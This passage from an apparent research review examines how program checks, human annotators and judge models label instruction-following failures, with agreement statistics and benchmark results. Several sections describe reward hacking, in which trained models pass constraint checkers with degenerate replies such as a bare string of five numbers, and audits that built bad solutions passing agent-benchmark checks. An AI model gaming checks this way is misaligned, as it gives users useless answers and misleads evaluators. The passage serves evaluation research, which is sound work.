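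The work cost about $15,000, or roughly $2.50 for each response in the final set. That figure includes material the team later discarded, so it overstates the cost of labelling one more response. At that rate, having people label the 40,000 responses that Rana labelled with a text search would have cost $100,000.

### How closely annotators agree

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of verdicts on which two annotators agree, but this looks impressive whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

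κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator gave verdicts at random but at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

In the first round of IF-RewardBench, annotators agreed on 92% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.67. These figures are consistent with each annotator marking about 86% of items as followed. Random verdicts at that rate would match 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76% of the time, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.67. The annotators achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance, which is respectable but far less consistent than a program that gives the same verdict every time.

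Wen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.87 for a later round of cross-checking, with 95% raw agreement. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because by then the team had removed some responses and only about 75% of the remaining items were labelled "followed", which lowers chance agreement to 62%. With that mix, the first round's 92% agreement would already have given a kappa of 0.79. The annotators in the later round could also see the earlier verdicts and reasons, so the earlier 0.67 is the better estimate of how far two people agree when they judge independently.

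Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, found higher agreement even though their annotators had a harder choice, marking each constraint as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Three people independently labelled the same tenth of the data, and Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.88. But that tenth was only about 14 of the 141 instructions, with some 65 constraints. In the full set, 85% of constraints were satisfied, so the sample probably contained only about ten of the failures and partial failures that people find hardest to label. The figure also combines eight types of constraint, from the presence of a word to the style of the response, so high agreement on the easy types could hide disagreement about style.

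It would be more useful to know how agreement varies with the type of instruction. ANCHOR, in which five evaluators labelled 480 items, provides one comparison, but it measures a judge model's agreement with people, not agreement among people. The judge's kappa against the evaluators' consensus was 0.78 overall and 0.86 on items that a rule could verify. Agreement must have been lower on the remaining items, which are the ones that most need human labels.

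IF-RewardBench also tested human labellers by having new annotators repeat the labelling. It compared their verdicts with the final labels using the F1 score, which is high only if a labeller finds most cases of a given kind and raises few false alarms. The new annotators scored 0.92 on followed items and 0.74 on items not followed. Human labels are therefore less dependable for items not followed, which include the overrides. The gap doesn't prove that people are careless about failures, because the rarer verdict usually gets a lower F1.

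### Can a judge model replace the annotators?

Judge models would remove most of the cost of human labeling if their verdicts matched people's. The best evidence that they match in this setting comes from the tuned judges of *Inverse IFEval*, whose accuracy ranged from 97.6% to 100% across the eight types of instruction. The team appears to have selected the judges and measured their accuracy on the same responses, which would make the figures somewhat too high.

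Experts had also done most of the interpreting for the judges. For five of the eight types, the chosen format gave the judge only the experts' scoring criteria and the response, without the question. A judge that works from such criteria is closer to a flexible checking program than to an annotator who has to infer what the user wanted.

Less tailored judges did worse. In IF-RewardBench, they received the same checklists as the human annotators and gave a verdict on each item:

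| Labeller | F1, followed | F1, not followed |
|---|---|---|
| New human annotators | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The leading judges were nearly as good as people at recognising success, but not at recognising failure. They generally did best on numerical and format constraints. They fell furthest behind people on style and on "situation" constraints, which ask the model to play a role or respond within a given scenario. So judges were least able to replace people on instructions that programs can't check. Newer judges may have narrowed the gap, although Wen and colleagues also found that stronger models' responses are harder to judge.

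A judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. In *MCJudgeBench*, 555 of the 653 constraints were satisfied, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge tested, was right 85.8% of the time, and most of the others fell below 85%. The judges were still more useful than a constant "yes" because they caught some failures. But they were especially poor at recognising partial satisfaction, which they labelled "yes" more often than "partial".

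Language models used as judges can also give different verdicts on the same material. When Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times with random sampling, GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave inconsistent verdicts on 9% of constraints, and Llama 3.2 3B on 35%. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was inconsistent on only 3%, but it wasn't among the best at identifying failures, so a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Even with random sampling turned off, changing the order or layout of the judge's prompt changed between 3% and 11% of verdicts.

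The evidence for Vasileva's objection that judges struggle with long lists of constraints is mixed. Wen and colleagues found that judges generally ranked responses less well as the number of constraints rose, but Lee and colleagues found that most judges were least consistent on instructions with only two constraints. A short list may leave more doubt about what each constraint requires.

Whether judges have a checklist can matter more than how long it is. In another test, Wen and colleagues asked judges to rank whole responses without one. About a fifth of the instructions with a system message came from a benchmark in which the developer and the user often make conflicting demands, and the correct ranking favors responses that obey the developer. On these, 14 of 16 judges produced rankings that were negatively correlated with the human ones, worse than random choice. They tended to reward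 responses that obeyed the user. A checklist prevents this error because people have already decided which instruction takes priority.

The PROBE policy audit produced the widest gap between people and a judge. Two annotators disagreed on only one of 208 cases, so the cases were evidently clear to them. They found violations in 20% of cases, while the judge flagged 77%. At least 74% of the judge's flags (57 of every 77) were therefore false by the human standard, even if it caught every violation the people found. High agreement between annotators doesn't ensure that a judge will agree with them.

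The judge in PROBE and the GPT-5-Pro judge in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* were too strict, while the judges in MCJudgeBench were too lenient towards partial failures. A researcher has to compare each judge's verdicts with human labels for the kind of instruction under study, because making every judge stricter or more lenient can't correct both errors.

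## Which overrides each kind of label misses

Suppose a user asks a model to explain to a young child why things fall, in under 50 words and without the word "gravity". A program counts the words and searches for the banned one, ignoring capital letters and matching whole words only. An annotator judges whether the child would get a short explanation in familiar words, which is presumably what the user wants. The two verdicts can combine in four ways:

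| | Intent followed | Intent not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Check passed | "The Earth pulls everything towards it. When you let go of a ball, the Earth pulls it down." | "Objects fall owing to the gravitational attraction between their mass and the Earth's." |
| Check failed | "Here's an answer without the word gravity: the Earth pulls everything towards it, so a ball drops when you let go." | "Things fall because of gravity." |

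The sentence about gravitational attraction gives the child the textbook term in a slightly different form. A whole-word search for "gravity" doesn't match it, so the program misses an override. The answer that opens by mentioning the ban contains a good explanation, but the search finds "gravity", so the program wrongly labels it an override.

Annotators can make both kinds of error too. They might pass a 53-word explanation because it reads well, or fail a clumsy one that meets every condition. Most experiments on labelling record whether a response broke an instruction, but not whether a habit caused the breach. These experiments can show how labels miss overrides, but they can seldom show how many are missed.

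### Instructions that no program can check

A program misses every override of an instruction that nobody can write a check for. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026), a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark built around eight literary classics, leaves out instructions such as "use formal register" and "avoid clichés". Any list of clichés would be incomplete, so a model could use one that wasn't on the list and still pass. The benchmark has 59 types of instruction, but it can't show whether models override a request to avoid clichés. Comparing its program labels with human labels wouldn't reveal this gap either, because none of its prompts contain the omitted instructions.

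Programs also have trouble checking whether a model stayed within the scope of an instruction. A user may ask a model to correct only the spelling of a paragraph, and the model may smooth the style as well. A program can list the words that changed, but a person has to judge which changes went beyond spelling. It is just as hard to check whether a model followed a counterfactual premise, as the question about H.G. Wells showed. These arguments concern what programs can detect, not how common such overrides are.

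Researchers sometimes replace a quality that a program cannot check with something it can count. For formal tone, Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured how often a response used forms such as "do not" instead of contractions. A long response full of slang could count as formal if it avoided contractions. In *CAPITU*, any word ending in "-inho" satisfies a request for diminutives, which often have that ending, so "vinho", the ordinary word for wine, would count. Bonás and colleagues chose this rule deliberately to test control over word endings, not grammar. The labels are right for that purpose but would be wrong for a researcher who wanted to know whether the model had used diminutives.

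### Keeping the letter and losing the purpose

In the game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using certain forbidden words, so that others can guess it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave models 194 cards from an Italian edition. The prompt banned each card's forbidden words and any word with the same root, and set a 30-word limit. A program then searched each description for the exact forbidden words, and reduced words to their stems or dictionary forms to find related ones.

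The team also ran the models without the ban, which gives a direct measure of the learned pattern:

| Model | Exact forbidden word, no ban | Exact forbidden word, with ban | Only a related form, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.1% | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning off | 55.2% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning on | 45.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

(The paper's text reports only related forms for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, but its results table gives 1.0% for exact words.)

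Without the ban, the models used a forbidden word in about half of their descriptions, so habit plausibly caused many of the breaches. A search for exact words would have missed about 9 of Gemma's 14 breaches and about 17 of the 48 breaches by gpt-oss-20b when run without reasoning.

Matching stems catches these cases, but it can also match too many other words. One card forbids the exclamation "per la miseria", which contains the Italian words for "for" and "the". When Candussio and colleagues used stems to block words before generation, the stems from this card alone blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and unrelated words such as "larghezza" (width). A labelling program that matched as broadly would flag a breach in almost any Italian sentence.

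Synonyms are even harder to label, because whether they are allowed depends on why the user banned the word. A shop that bans "cheap" from its adverts probably doesn't want "cut-price" either, whereas a Taboo player depends on synonyms. To label these cases, a program needs a list of the forbidden synonyms, and an annotator needs to know the reason for the ban.

A response can also defeat an instruction's purpose without violating its wording. Saying the target word ruins a game of Taboo, but the prompt didn't forbid it, because the team wanted to see how often the models would say it anyway. When the team blocked the forbidden words in advance, gpt-oss-20b without reasoning used none of them, but 17.5% of its descriptions contained the target, up from 3.1% with the prompt alone. A search for the forbidden words passes all of these descriptions.

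Other descriptions were fluent but useless. Gemma described "semolino" (semolina) as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear. The team flagged 25 of the 160 entries in the human evaluation as having an inappropriate description. Depending on the model, between 72% and 97% of the prompted descriptions obeyed the rules. But human readers guessed the target from only 23% of the prompted descriptions they saw, compared with 85% of those that other people had written with time to think. Guessing tests whether a description serves its purpose without asking anyone for an opinion of it. A bad description isn't necessarily an override, though, since the model may just be bad at the game.

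Sometimes a model satisfies the constraint but abandons the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt from IFBench, the benchmark of less familiar constraints, that asked for exactly five numbers in the response. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. Without the constraint, it gave a substantial explanation. Three judge models rated that explanation 9.33 out of 10 on average, and the five-number reply 2.00.

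Among the leading models in the study, those with higher constraint scores tended to get lower ratings for answer quality. Judge models gave these ratings using a prompt that also mentions conformity to the constraints, so the ratings don't fully separate quality from obedience, though the reply with the five numbers is clearly not an answer.

Training on program checks produces more answers that pass the check but are otherwise poor, as Pyatkin and colleagues had noticed. Yoon and colleagues trained small models in five configurations with the checks as a reward. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 27% to 45%, while quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0. On prompts where training changed the program's label from fail to pass, quality fell by 2.05 points.

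*LIFT* (2026) tracked the decline during training. With a reward that checked only the wording, the median answer of Qwen2.5-7B shrank from 114 words to 18 after 390 steps. By then, 38% of its responses had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. One prompt asked a mathematics question and required three levels of nested quotation marks. The model answered with a string of numbers and quotation marks and received the full score. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) adds a model's judgement of intent to its scripts because models in training learn to exploit the scripts.

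Training has given these models a habit of satisfying the checker, and that habit determines the response even though the user explicitly asked for an answer. The reply with five numbers may well meet the definition of an override, but the program labels it "followed".

The problem doesn't affect every benchmark equally. Bonás and colleagues warn that a model could satisfy a request for an 80-word summary by writing "resumo" (summary) 80 times, or a request for three adverbs ending in "-mente" by writing "realmente realmente realmente". Yet the judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gave each of their 18 models an average coherence score above 0.91 out of 1. The judge may have been lenient, but the difficulty of the constraints probably matters too. Yoon and colleagues found that quality fell most with constraints on individual words, which were the hardest for their models before training.

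### Overrides outside the checked text

Program checks usually cover only the final answer. The Taboo program ignored what gpt-oss-20b wrote while reasoning, which is reasonable because only the description counts in that game. Ignoring the reasoning would be a mistake if the instruction were about how to do the work. For example, if a user asks for a solution that avoids the standard formula, a model can apply the formula in its reasoning and then present the correct number, and a program can't tell from the number alone which method the model used.

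The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with agents, which are models that act by running code or using other software. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checks of several agent benchmarks, partly with a language model that read the checking code and wrote bad solutions. It counted a flaw as confirmed only if one of these solutions passed the real check. One check on a statistical analysis searches the script for five patterns, and a single line of code that never runs satisfies all five. Another compares five totals and gives full marks when a program assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". In the software benchmark DeepSWE, the checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the correct solution even with one block of its changes removed.

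The auditors built these failures on purpose, so the figures don't measure how often models produce them. An override could pass the check in the same way. A model told to use one statistical method could use its usual one instead, and its script might still contain the patterns the check looks for.

Human labels help here only if annotators see the relevant material. An annotator who reads only an agent's final message gets no more information about its actions than a text search would provide. Reading the full record takes much longer, and annotators need to understand the code to recognise that the agent used the wrong method.

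### Broken text that passes

The repetition loops in the study by Balp-Straffon and colleagues show that a pass can be misleading. The team tested each way of altering Llama-3.1-8B's activations on 768 responses to four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bullets or numbers, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word.

At the setting where 98.3% of the responses were repetition loops, the programs scored compliance with the developer at 0.276. The unaltered model scored 0.132, so the method seemed to have doubled compliance. A score of 0.276 corresponds to about 212 of the 768 responses, but only about 13 responses were not loops, so at least 199 of the 212 apparent successes were loops.

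Checks that look for the absence of something are a likely cause. A loop with no past-tense verbs can pass as present tense, and a loop that isn't valid JSON can pass as plain text. The team documented a related error in a coherent response. Their tense check treated a lack of past-tense verbs as evidence of the present tense. When asked about saving money, the altered model wrote sentences such as "You will not be able to go on vacation". The check labeled the response as present tense, although that sentence is in the future tense and gives no advice.

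In response, the team labelled every output for quality with a set of rules and introduced a "genuine" compliance rate:

genuine rate = |S ∩ G| / |G|

Here S is the set of responses that the program counts as following the developer, G is the set that the quality rules count as genuine, and the bars give the number of responses in a set. The unaltered model had a genuine rate of 0.132. The method worked at its best setting, where it raised that rate to 0.530, but not at the setting with the loops.

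The genuine rate also has a weakness, because its denominator excludes every broken response. At the setting with the loops, the rate could be based on at most about 13 cases. A method that broke nearly every response could still have a high genuine rate on the few that remained, so reports should also give the share of genuine responses.

A program check can detect repetition, but it would be hard to write one that catches the semolina clue, which is grammatical and varied but wrong. A human annotator would quickly notice either problem.

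### When a program rejects an obedient response

Formatting causes many false alarms, which the loose rule is meant to remove. The rule's effect varies a lot between models. On the 200 single-turn prompts of *CAPITU*, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 73.5% under the strict rule and 84.0% under the loose one, a difference of 21 prompts, while GPT-5.2 scored the same under both. Comparing the two models with strict labels would overstate the difference in how well they follow instructions.

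Some of those 21 failures may still be real overrides. If the user wants the response to begin with a certain word and the model puts a heading above it, a formatting habit has overridden an explicit instruction, but the loose rule discards the heading and labels the response "followed". The strict label is a false alarm only if the user would not have minded the heading.

Opening remarks cause the same problem for checks of word bans. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B commented openly on the conflicting instructions in 34% of its responses, and such comments can repeat a banned word. Their program therefore ignores banned words that appear in quotation marks or with emphasis. That rule would probably also pass "We call this pull **gravity**" as an answer to the child's question, even though it breaks the ban.

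Every looser rule can only turn failures into passes, so it can remove false alarms but can also add false passes. For example, deleting the first line before checking lets a good explanation pass when it follows a remark about the ban, but it also passes a response whose first line is "Gravity pulls things down" and whose second is "That's why your ball drops".

Programs that check mathematical answers can be too strict or too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such programs, found that those based on rules fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and had usually been rejected over a difference in language, format or notation. But one of the more lenient checkers accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger. The percentages may not be the same for programs that check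 instructions, but the people who write those programs also have to decide which differences to ignore.

A program can also check the wrong text. Vasileva asked models to put their answers between two tags and scored only the text inside. If the tags were missing, the program scored the whole response, which might include the model's reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the tags only 47% of the time, so a banned word that appeared in its reasoning but not in its answer could count as a breach. Omitting the tags is also a failure to follow instructions, as Vasileva notes, but a different one from using a banned word.

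Extraction errors can also produce false passes. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026), GPT-4.1 passed each response to the checking functions. In 23 cases it changed the text instead of copying it, and the changed version satisfied an instruction that the original had broken. These were all of the system's false passes.

Other false alarms come from the benchmark itself. Dong and colleagues found an IFEval prompt that required at least four "#" characters, although the checking function could count only the letters a to z. Another prompt told the model to repeat a sentence containing commas exactly, but also to avoid commas. No response could do both, so a failure on that prompt isn't evidence that a habit overrode the instruction.

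Audits against human labels are encouraging but small. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compared 19 programs with hand labels made without seeing the programs' results. After the team corrected a program that mistook the opening line of a code block for a title, 18 of the 19 matched the hand labels exactly. The remaining program, which checked for at least two named sources, wrongly rejected three of 15 responses. Each comparison used 15 to 31 labels, and a program that errs in 10% of cases would still match 15 out of 15 labels about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21).

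### What annotators overlook

Experiments have measured how often annotators agree, but agreement rates don't show which breaches they all overlook. The claims about counts and letters therefore rest mostly on argument, though Vasileva provides some indirect support. Her programs give each response a partial score as well as a pass or fail. If the instruction asks for 50 words, a 48-word response scores about 0.96 and still fails.

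When the instruction banned a letter, models passed only 51% of the checks, but their average partial score was close to 100%, so the typical failure must have contained the banned letter only a few times. Someone reading for meaning could easily miss it, just as few people could tell a 49-word explanation from a 53-word one without counting. An annotator with a search function would do much better, but would then be relying on a program.

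Long responses presumably make this worse, and so do long lists of constraints, because the annotator has to reread the text for each constraint. The effect may depend on where the breach occurs. In the responses Vasileva examined that failed to avoid a letter, 71% of the violations came in the first fifth of the response. An annotator whose attention fades towards the end would still have a fair chance of seeing those.

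In the Taboo study, Candussio and colleagues also asked people to describe the targets. Of 39 spontaneous descriptions, 97.4% avoided the exact forbidden words, but only 82.1% also avoided related forms. When people had time to prepare a written description, 97.5% avoided both. These people were playing the game, not labelling, so the results don't measure annotators' errors, but they make it plausible that people who work quickly miss related forms.

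Annotators may also miss breaches in fluent writing. Someone who enjoys a clear explanation of falling has little reason to go back and look for the forbidden word "gravity" in its fifth sentence. This too is an argument rather than a finding. Asking annotators about each constraint separately should reduce the risk.

Shared conventions are more worrying, because they could make annotators miss the habits that the researcher wants to study. If annotators share the tastes of the people who wrote the model's training examples, a polite opening or a tidy list may look too normal for them to notice that it breaks an instruction. For example, if the user asks for an answer with no introduction and the model begins with "Great question!", an annotator who reads hundreds of such openings may skip over it.

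A program can reflect its author's tastes. For example, when an instruction forbids an introduction, the loose rule makes the program miss the same overrides that an annotator might miss.

### When a poor response looks disobedient

Annotators may also record an override when the model obeyed but answered badly. "Things fall because down is where they go" is short, suits a child's vocabulary and doesn't mention gravity, but it explains nothing. An annotator might reasonably mark the request for an explanation as not followed, even though the model obeyed the ban on mentioning gravity. If the whole response gets a single label, nobody can tell whether the annotator meant that the model failed to explain or that it broke the ban.

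Yoon and colleagues prompted their judge models to give one score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and conformity to the constraints, which is a clear example of this problem. Such a score may be adequate for comparing the general quality of answers, but if a researcher labeled every response scoring below 5 as disobedient, dull but obedient responses would count as breaches. People given the same question would probably mix these qualities too, although this is an inference and not an experimental finding.

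Annotators can also enforce a rule that the user never gave. Candussio and colleagues tried a second version of their prompt that dropped the rule about shared roots and banned only the listed words. A description that uses a related form of a listed word violates the first prompt but not the second. An annotator who knows Taboo well might wrongly mark it as a violation of both, because the usual rules of the game forbid related forms.

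The table sets the main types of override against the two sources of labels, together with the kind of evidence for each:

| Type of override | Program label | Human label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact banned word in the answer | Catches it | Usually catches it, less surely in long text | Argument |
| Related form of a banned word | Misses it unless the program matches stems | Catches it if the annotator knows that the ban covers it | Experiment by Candussio and colleagues for programs; argument for people |
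| Stray letter or a few words over the limit | Catches it | Often misses it | Argument, with indirect support from Vasileva |
| Usual tone, wider scope or a corrected premise | Has no reliable check | Can catch it, with some disagreement | Argument; Bonás and colleagues excluded tone for this reason |
| Constraint met but request ignored | Misses it | Catches it | Experiments by Yoon and colleagues and in *LIFT*, both without human labels |
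| Customary method in reasoning or code | Misses it if the check covers only the result | Misses it unless the annotator reads the work | Solutions built for *Veritas*; otherwise argument |
| Usual tense or format, hidden in broken text | May pass it | Catches the broken text | Experiment by Balp-Straffon and colleagues for programs; argument for people |
| Habitual opening or layout that the annotator shares | Catches it under a strict rule, may excuse it under a loose one | May miss it | Argument |

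## Telling an override from an ordinary failure

Suppose a user asks for a product description of exactly 300 words and the model writes 281. A program counts the words and labels the instruction "not followed", and an annotator who checks the count agrees. Both are right about the outcome, but nothing suggests that a habit from training led the model to write 281 words. A simpler explanation is that language models are bad at counting the words they write.

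Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, measured how well models follow length instructions. They gave 26 models writing tasks with target lengths from 16 to 8,192 words and scored each response out of 100. A response of exactly the right length scores 100, one 10% too short scores 61, and one 10% too long scores 82. When the task required an exact length, 23 of the models averaged below 60. The team found that models couldn't accurately tell how many words they had already written, and suspects that this contributed to the failures.

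An override is a failure with a particular cause, and the 281-word description doesn't have that cause. If a test set labels every broken instruction as an override, a detector that correctly gives this description a low score is marked wrong.

### A test in three parts

A failure can reasonably count as an override if it meets three conditions:

1. Breach: the response broke the instruction.
2. Habit: without the instruction, the model tends to produce the same pattern.
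3. Ability: the model can comply when nothing pulls the other way.

A program or a person can establish the breach from the response, but habit and ability concern what the model does with other prompts.

Besides rerunning the prompt without the instruction, a researcher can check whether the error is the answer a habit would produce. *CogBattery* (2026) gave models a text version of the Stroop task, in which the participant has to name the colour of a word and ignore the word itself. When the word named a different colour, the models were wrong in 44.5% of trials. They answered with the word in 37.6% of trials, so about 84% of their errors were what a habit of reading would produce. People answered with the word in only 4% of such trials.

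A test of whether a model can follow an instruction needs a prompt in which the model has to act on the instruction to succeed but has no strong habit to overcome. In the same task, the models were right in 92.6% of trials when the word and the colour matched, but this doesn't show that they could name colours, because a model that simply read the word would also be right. Similarly, banning "Paris" in a question about the boiling point of water doesn't test whether a model can follow a ban, because even a model that ignores bans will pass.

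Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, built such prompts for instructions that redefine a word. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". Under the instruction, "forest" is a better answer than "hospital". The control prompt gives the same definition to a word with only weak associations, such as "class", and compares the same two answers. For each prompt, Wang calculated

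S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, S averaged 16.64 over six control words and fell to 8.03 with "doctor". The difference of 8.61 measures how far the familiar meaning interfered. A separate prompt with no definition measured how strongly the model preferred "hospital" to begin with. That preference predicted the amount of interference for most kinds of redefinition, though not when the prompt swapped a word with its opposite.

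Even with "doctor", a score of 8.03 means that "forest" was about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital". The model had both the habit and the ability, but it followed the instruction by a wide margin. An outcome label would record only a success, although the habit had cut that margin by about half.

A model's ability is also a matter of degree. The eight models that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested followed each instruction at least 94% of the time when no other instruction conflicted with it, so inability can explain few of their failures under conflict. If a model follows an instruction only half the time under ideal conditions, a single failure is very weak evidence of the cause.

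### A banned word and a word count

When the model answers "Paris" after the user has banned the word, a text search establishes the breach. The habit is clear if the model almost always answers "Paris" without the ban. To test ability, a researcher could ask the model to describe the French capital by its river. If it writes "the city on the Seine", it had an acceptable answer available. It also helps to know that the model obeys some bans on words it would otherwise use. Rana found this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. On 465 of the 903 prompts where the model had at least an 80% chance of saying the word without a ban, its most probable answer under the ban avoided the word. With all three conditions met, "Paris" is very probably an override.

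Rana's own prompts leave slightly more doubt, because they also required an answer of exactly one English word. That rules out paraphrases such as "the city on the Seine", and often no correct one-word answer remains. A model that says "Paris" may be following a general habit of answering correctly. This would still be an override, but a detector built to find a pull towards one particular word might target the wrong thing.

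When models miss a requested word count, they usually miss it narrowly. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 short questions and asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. With the plain instruction "Answer using exactly N words", 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, complied 49.5% of the time on average. The mean error over all responses was 0.71 words, so the responses that missed were off by about 1.4 words on average.

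In a second run with the same instruction, 31.5% of responses were too short and 19.3% were too long, whereas a habit of writing longer answers should have made most of the misses too long. The ability condition is also unmet, since the models had no easier setting in which they reliably hit the word count. It is therefore best to treat an answer of seven words instead of eight as an ordinary failure.

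Fluency might still explain some near misses, because the most natural sentence may have nine words when the user wants eight. A researcher could check this by asking for a list of eight fruits, which requires counting but no sentence. If the model gets the list right and the sentence wrong, fluency becomes a more plausible cause.

Some length failures do pass the test. Suppose the user asks for eight words and the model writes a 60-word paragraph, much like the one it writes without the limit. If the model gets within a word or two of eight on other questions, it can be brief, so this is probably an override. A program that reports only "not followed" gives the 60-word paragraph the same label as a seven-word answer, but the word count it already calculated can separate them.

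The ability check also has to use the same wording of the instruction as the conflict test. When Zhan and colleagues changed the request to "Avoid using any number of words other than N", compliance fell from 49.5% to 28.9%. In a comparison of nine models, an affirmative sentence that put the number at the end also reduced compliance, from 54.9% to 36.7%. A researcher who tests ability with the plain wording and conflict with a harder one might attribute a difference to habit when the wording caused it.

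### How the pull of a banned word predicts failure

Rana's study comes closest to measuring the habit condition for a whole test set. It has 2,500 prompts, 500 each from idioms, facts, common knowledge, creative completions and surreal scenes. Each has one expected word, such as "beans" after "Spill the". To confirm that a prompt calls for its word, Rana showed it to a judge model without revealing the word and kept the prompt only if the judge's best one-word answer matched. The expected words in the final set range from ones the tested model hardly ever says to ones it nearly always says.

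The measure of the habit is P₀, the probability of the word before the user bans it:

P₀ = Σ P(v) × P(the word ends after v)

Here v runs over the word's spellings, P(v) is the probability that the answer starts with v, and the second factor excludes longer words such as "Parisian".

Rana then added the ban, drew 16 responses to each prompt and labelled all 40,000 with the whole-word search. A logistic curve, a standard way to relate a number to the chance of an event, gave this fit:

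p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀))

If P₀ is 0.1, the sum in the inner brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, and the predicted violation rate is 1 / (1 + e^2.674) ≈ 6.5%. If P₀ is 0.9, the sum is −0.466 and the predicted rate is about 38.6%. The table compares the curve at the middle of each range with the rate that Rana observed:

| P₀ | Prompts | Predicted at the midpoint | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
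| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 10.7% | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 17.2% | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 26.5% | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 38.6% | 43.9% |

The comparison is rough because the average P₀ in a range may not be at its midpoint, but the trend is clear. A violation is about eight times as likely when the habit is strong as when it is weak. The ban still works more often than not, since the curve predicts a violation rate of only 45% even for a word the model is certain to say without the ban.

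These rates also give an estimate of how many violations are due to the habit. If v is the violation rate when the habit is strong and u is the rate when it is weak, the share of the strong-habit violations that the habit accounts for is

(v − u) / v = (43.9 − 5.4) / 43.9 ≈ 88%

This assumes that other causes of failure are equally common in both groups, which may not be true. It also applies only to the group as a whole, so it can't show which responses belong to the 88%.

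P₀ is a poor guide to individual cases. The curve fits the five averages well, with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit, but a comparable measure for single responses is only 0.165. Among prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, the average probability of the word's first token without the ban was 0.94 for those that went on to fail and 0.93 for those that went on to succeed. Under the ban, it was still 0.86 in the failures but dropped to 0.22 in the successes. Rana traced this difference in the ban's effect to the last six of the model's 28 layers, where the failures show a stronger push towards the word and a weaker push against it.

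### When the ban brings up the word

Some failures don't meet the habit condition. For this analysis, Rana classified each prompt by its greedy response, and 624 of the 2,500 prompts failed. In 62 of these, P₀ was below 0.2, so the model would seldom have said the word if the user hadn't mentioned it. The ban raised its probability by 0.41 on average. A text search correctly finds the banned word in these responses, but the model probably said it because the ban mentioned it.

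Another 438 failures had a P₀ of at least 0.8 and clearly meet the habit condition. The remaining 124 lie in between. The program checks give all 624 failures the same label, but between 70% and 90% of them count as overrides, depending on where a researcher sets the threshold for "tends to produce".

Rana also sorts the failures by how the ban changed the word's probability. The ban raised it in 27% of failures, lowered it by more than 0.1 in 40%, and made little difference in the other 33%. Rana calls only the 40% "override failures", a narrower meaning than the one used here. If a ban has almost no effect and the model gives its usual answer, the habit still determined the response. Even where the ban raised the probability, the increase may have been only from 0.95 to 0.97, and the habit alone would have been enough to produce the word.

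It would help to repeat the failed prompts with a ban that doesn't name the word, such as "Do not mention any cities". If the model then complies, naming the word probably caused the failure. Rana recommends such wordings to users but did not test them.

The study also shows how easily a researcher can mistake a common feature for a cause. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it computes the next one. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word in the ban than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it also did so in 93% of successes, so this pattern does not by itself explain the failures. The first version of Rana's paper sorted failures by such patterns without measuring how common they were among successes. The corrected version added that comparison, which requires outcome labels to identify the successes.

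An intervention gives better evidence of cause than a correlation does. Rana copied the activations of one layer at a time from the run without the ban into the run with it. In successes, copying the late layers raised the probability of the word by up to 0.38, so those layers had been suppressing the word in response to the ban. In failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, as if the ban had been promoting the word. But the experiment used equal numbers of prompts from each of the five ranges of P₀, 250 in all. Failures with a P₀ of at least 0.8 make up 70% of all failures but only about a fifth of those in the experiment, so the average may not represent the typical override.

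### Looking for the cause in the reasoning

Reasoning models offer another source of evidence, since their written steps may show where things went wrong. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used these reasoning traces to study conflicts between a developer's instruction in the system message and a later request from the user. The developer's instruction takes priority, and a model can fail to follow it in three ways:

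- In an identification failure, the trace leaves out or misstates a relevant instruction.
- In a resolution failure, the trace contains the relevant instructions but settles the conflict wrongly, for example by putting the user first.
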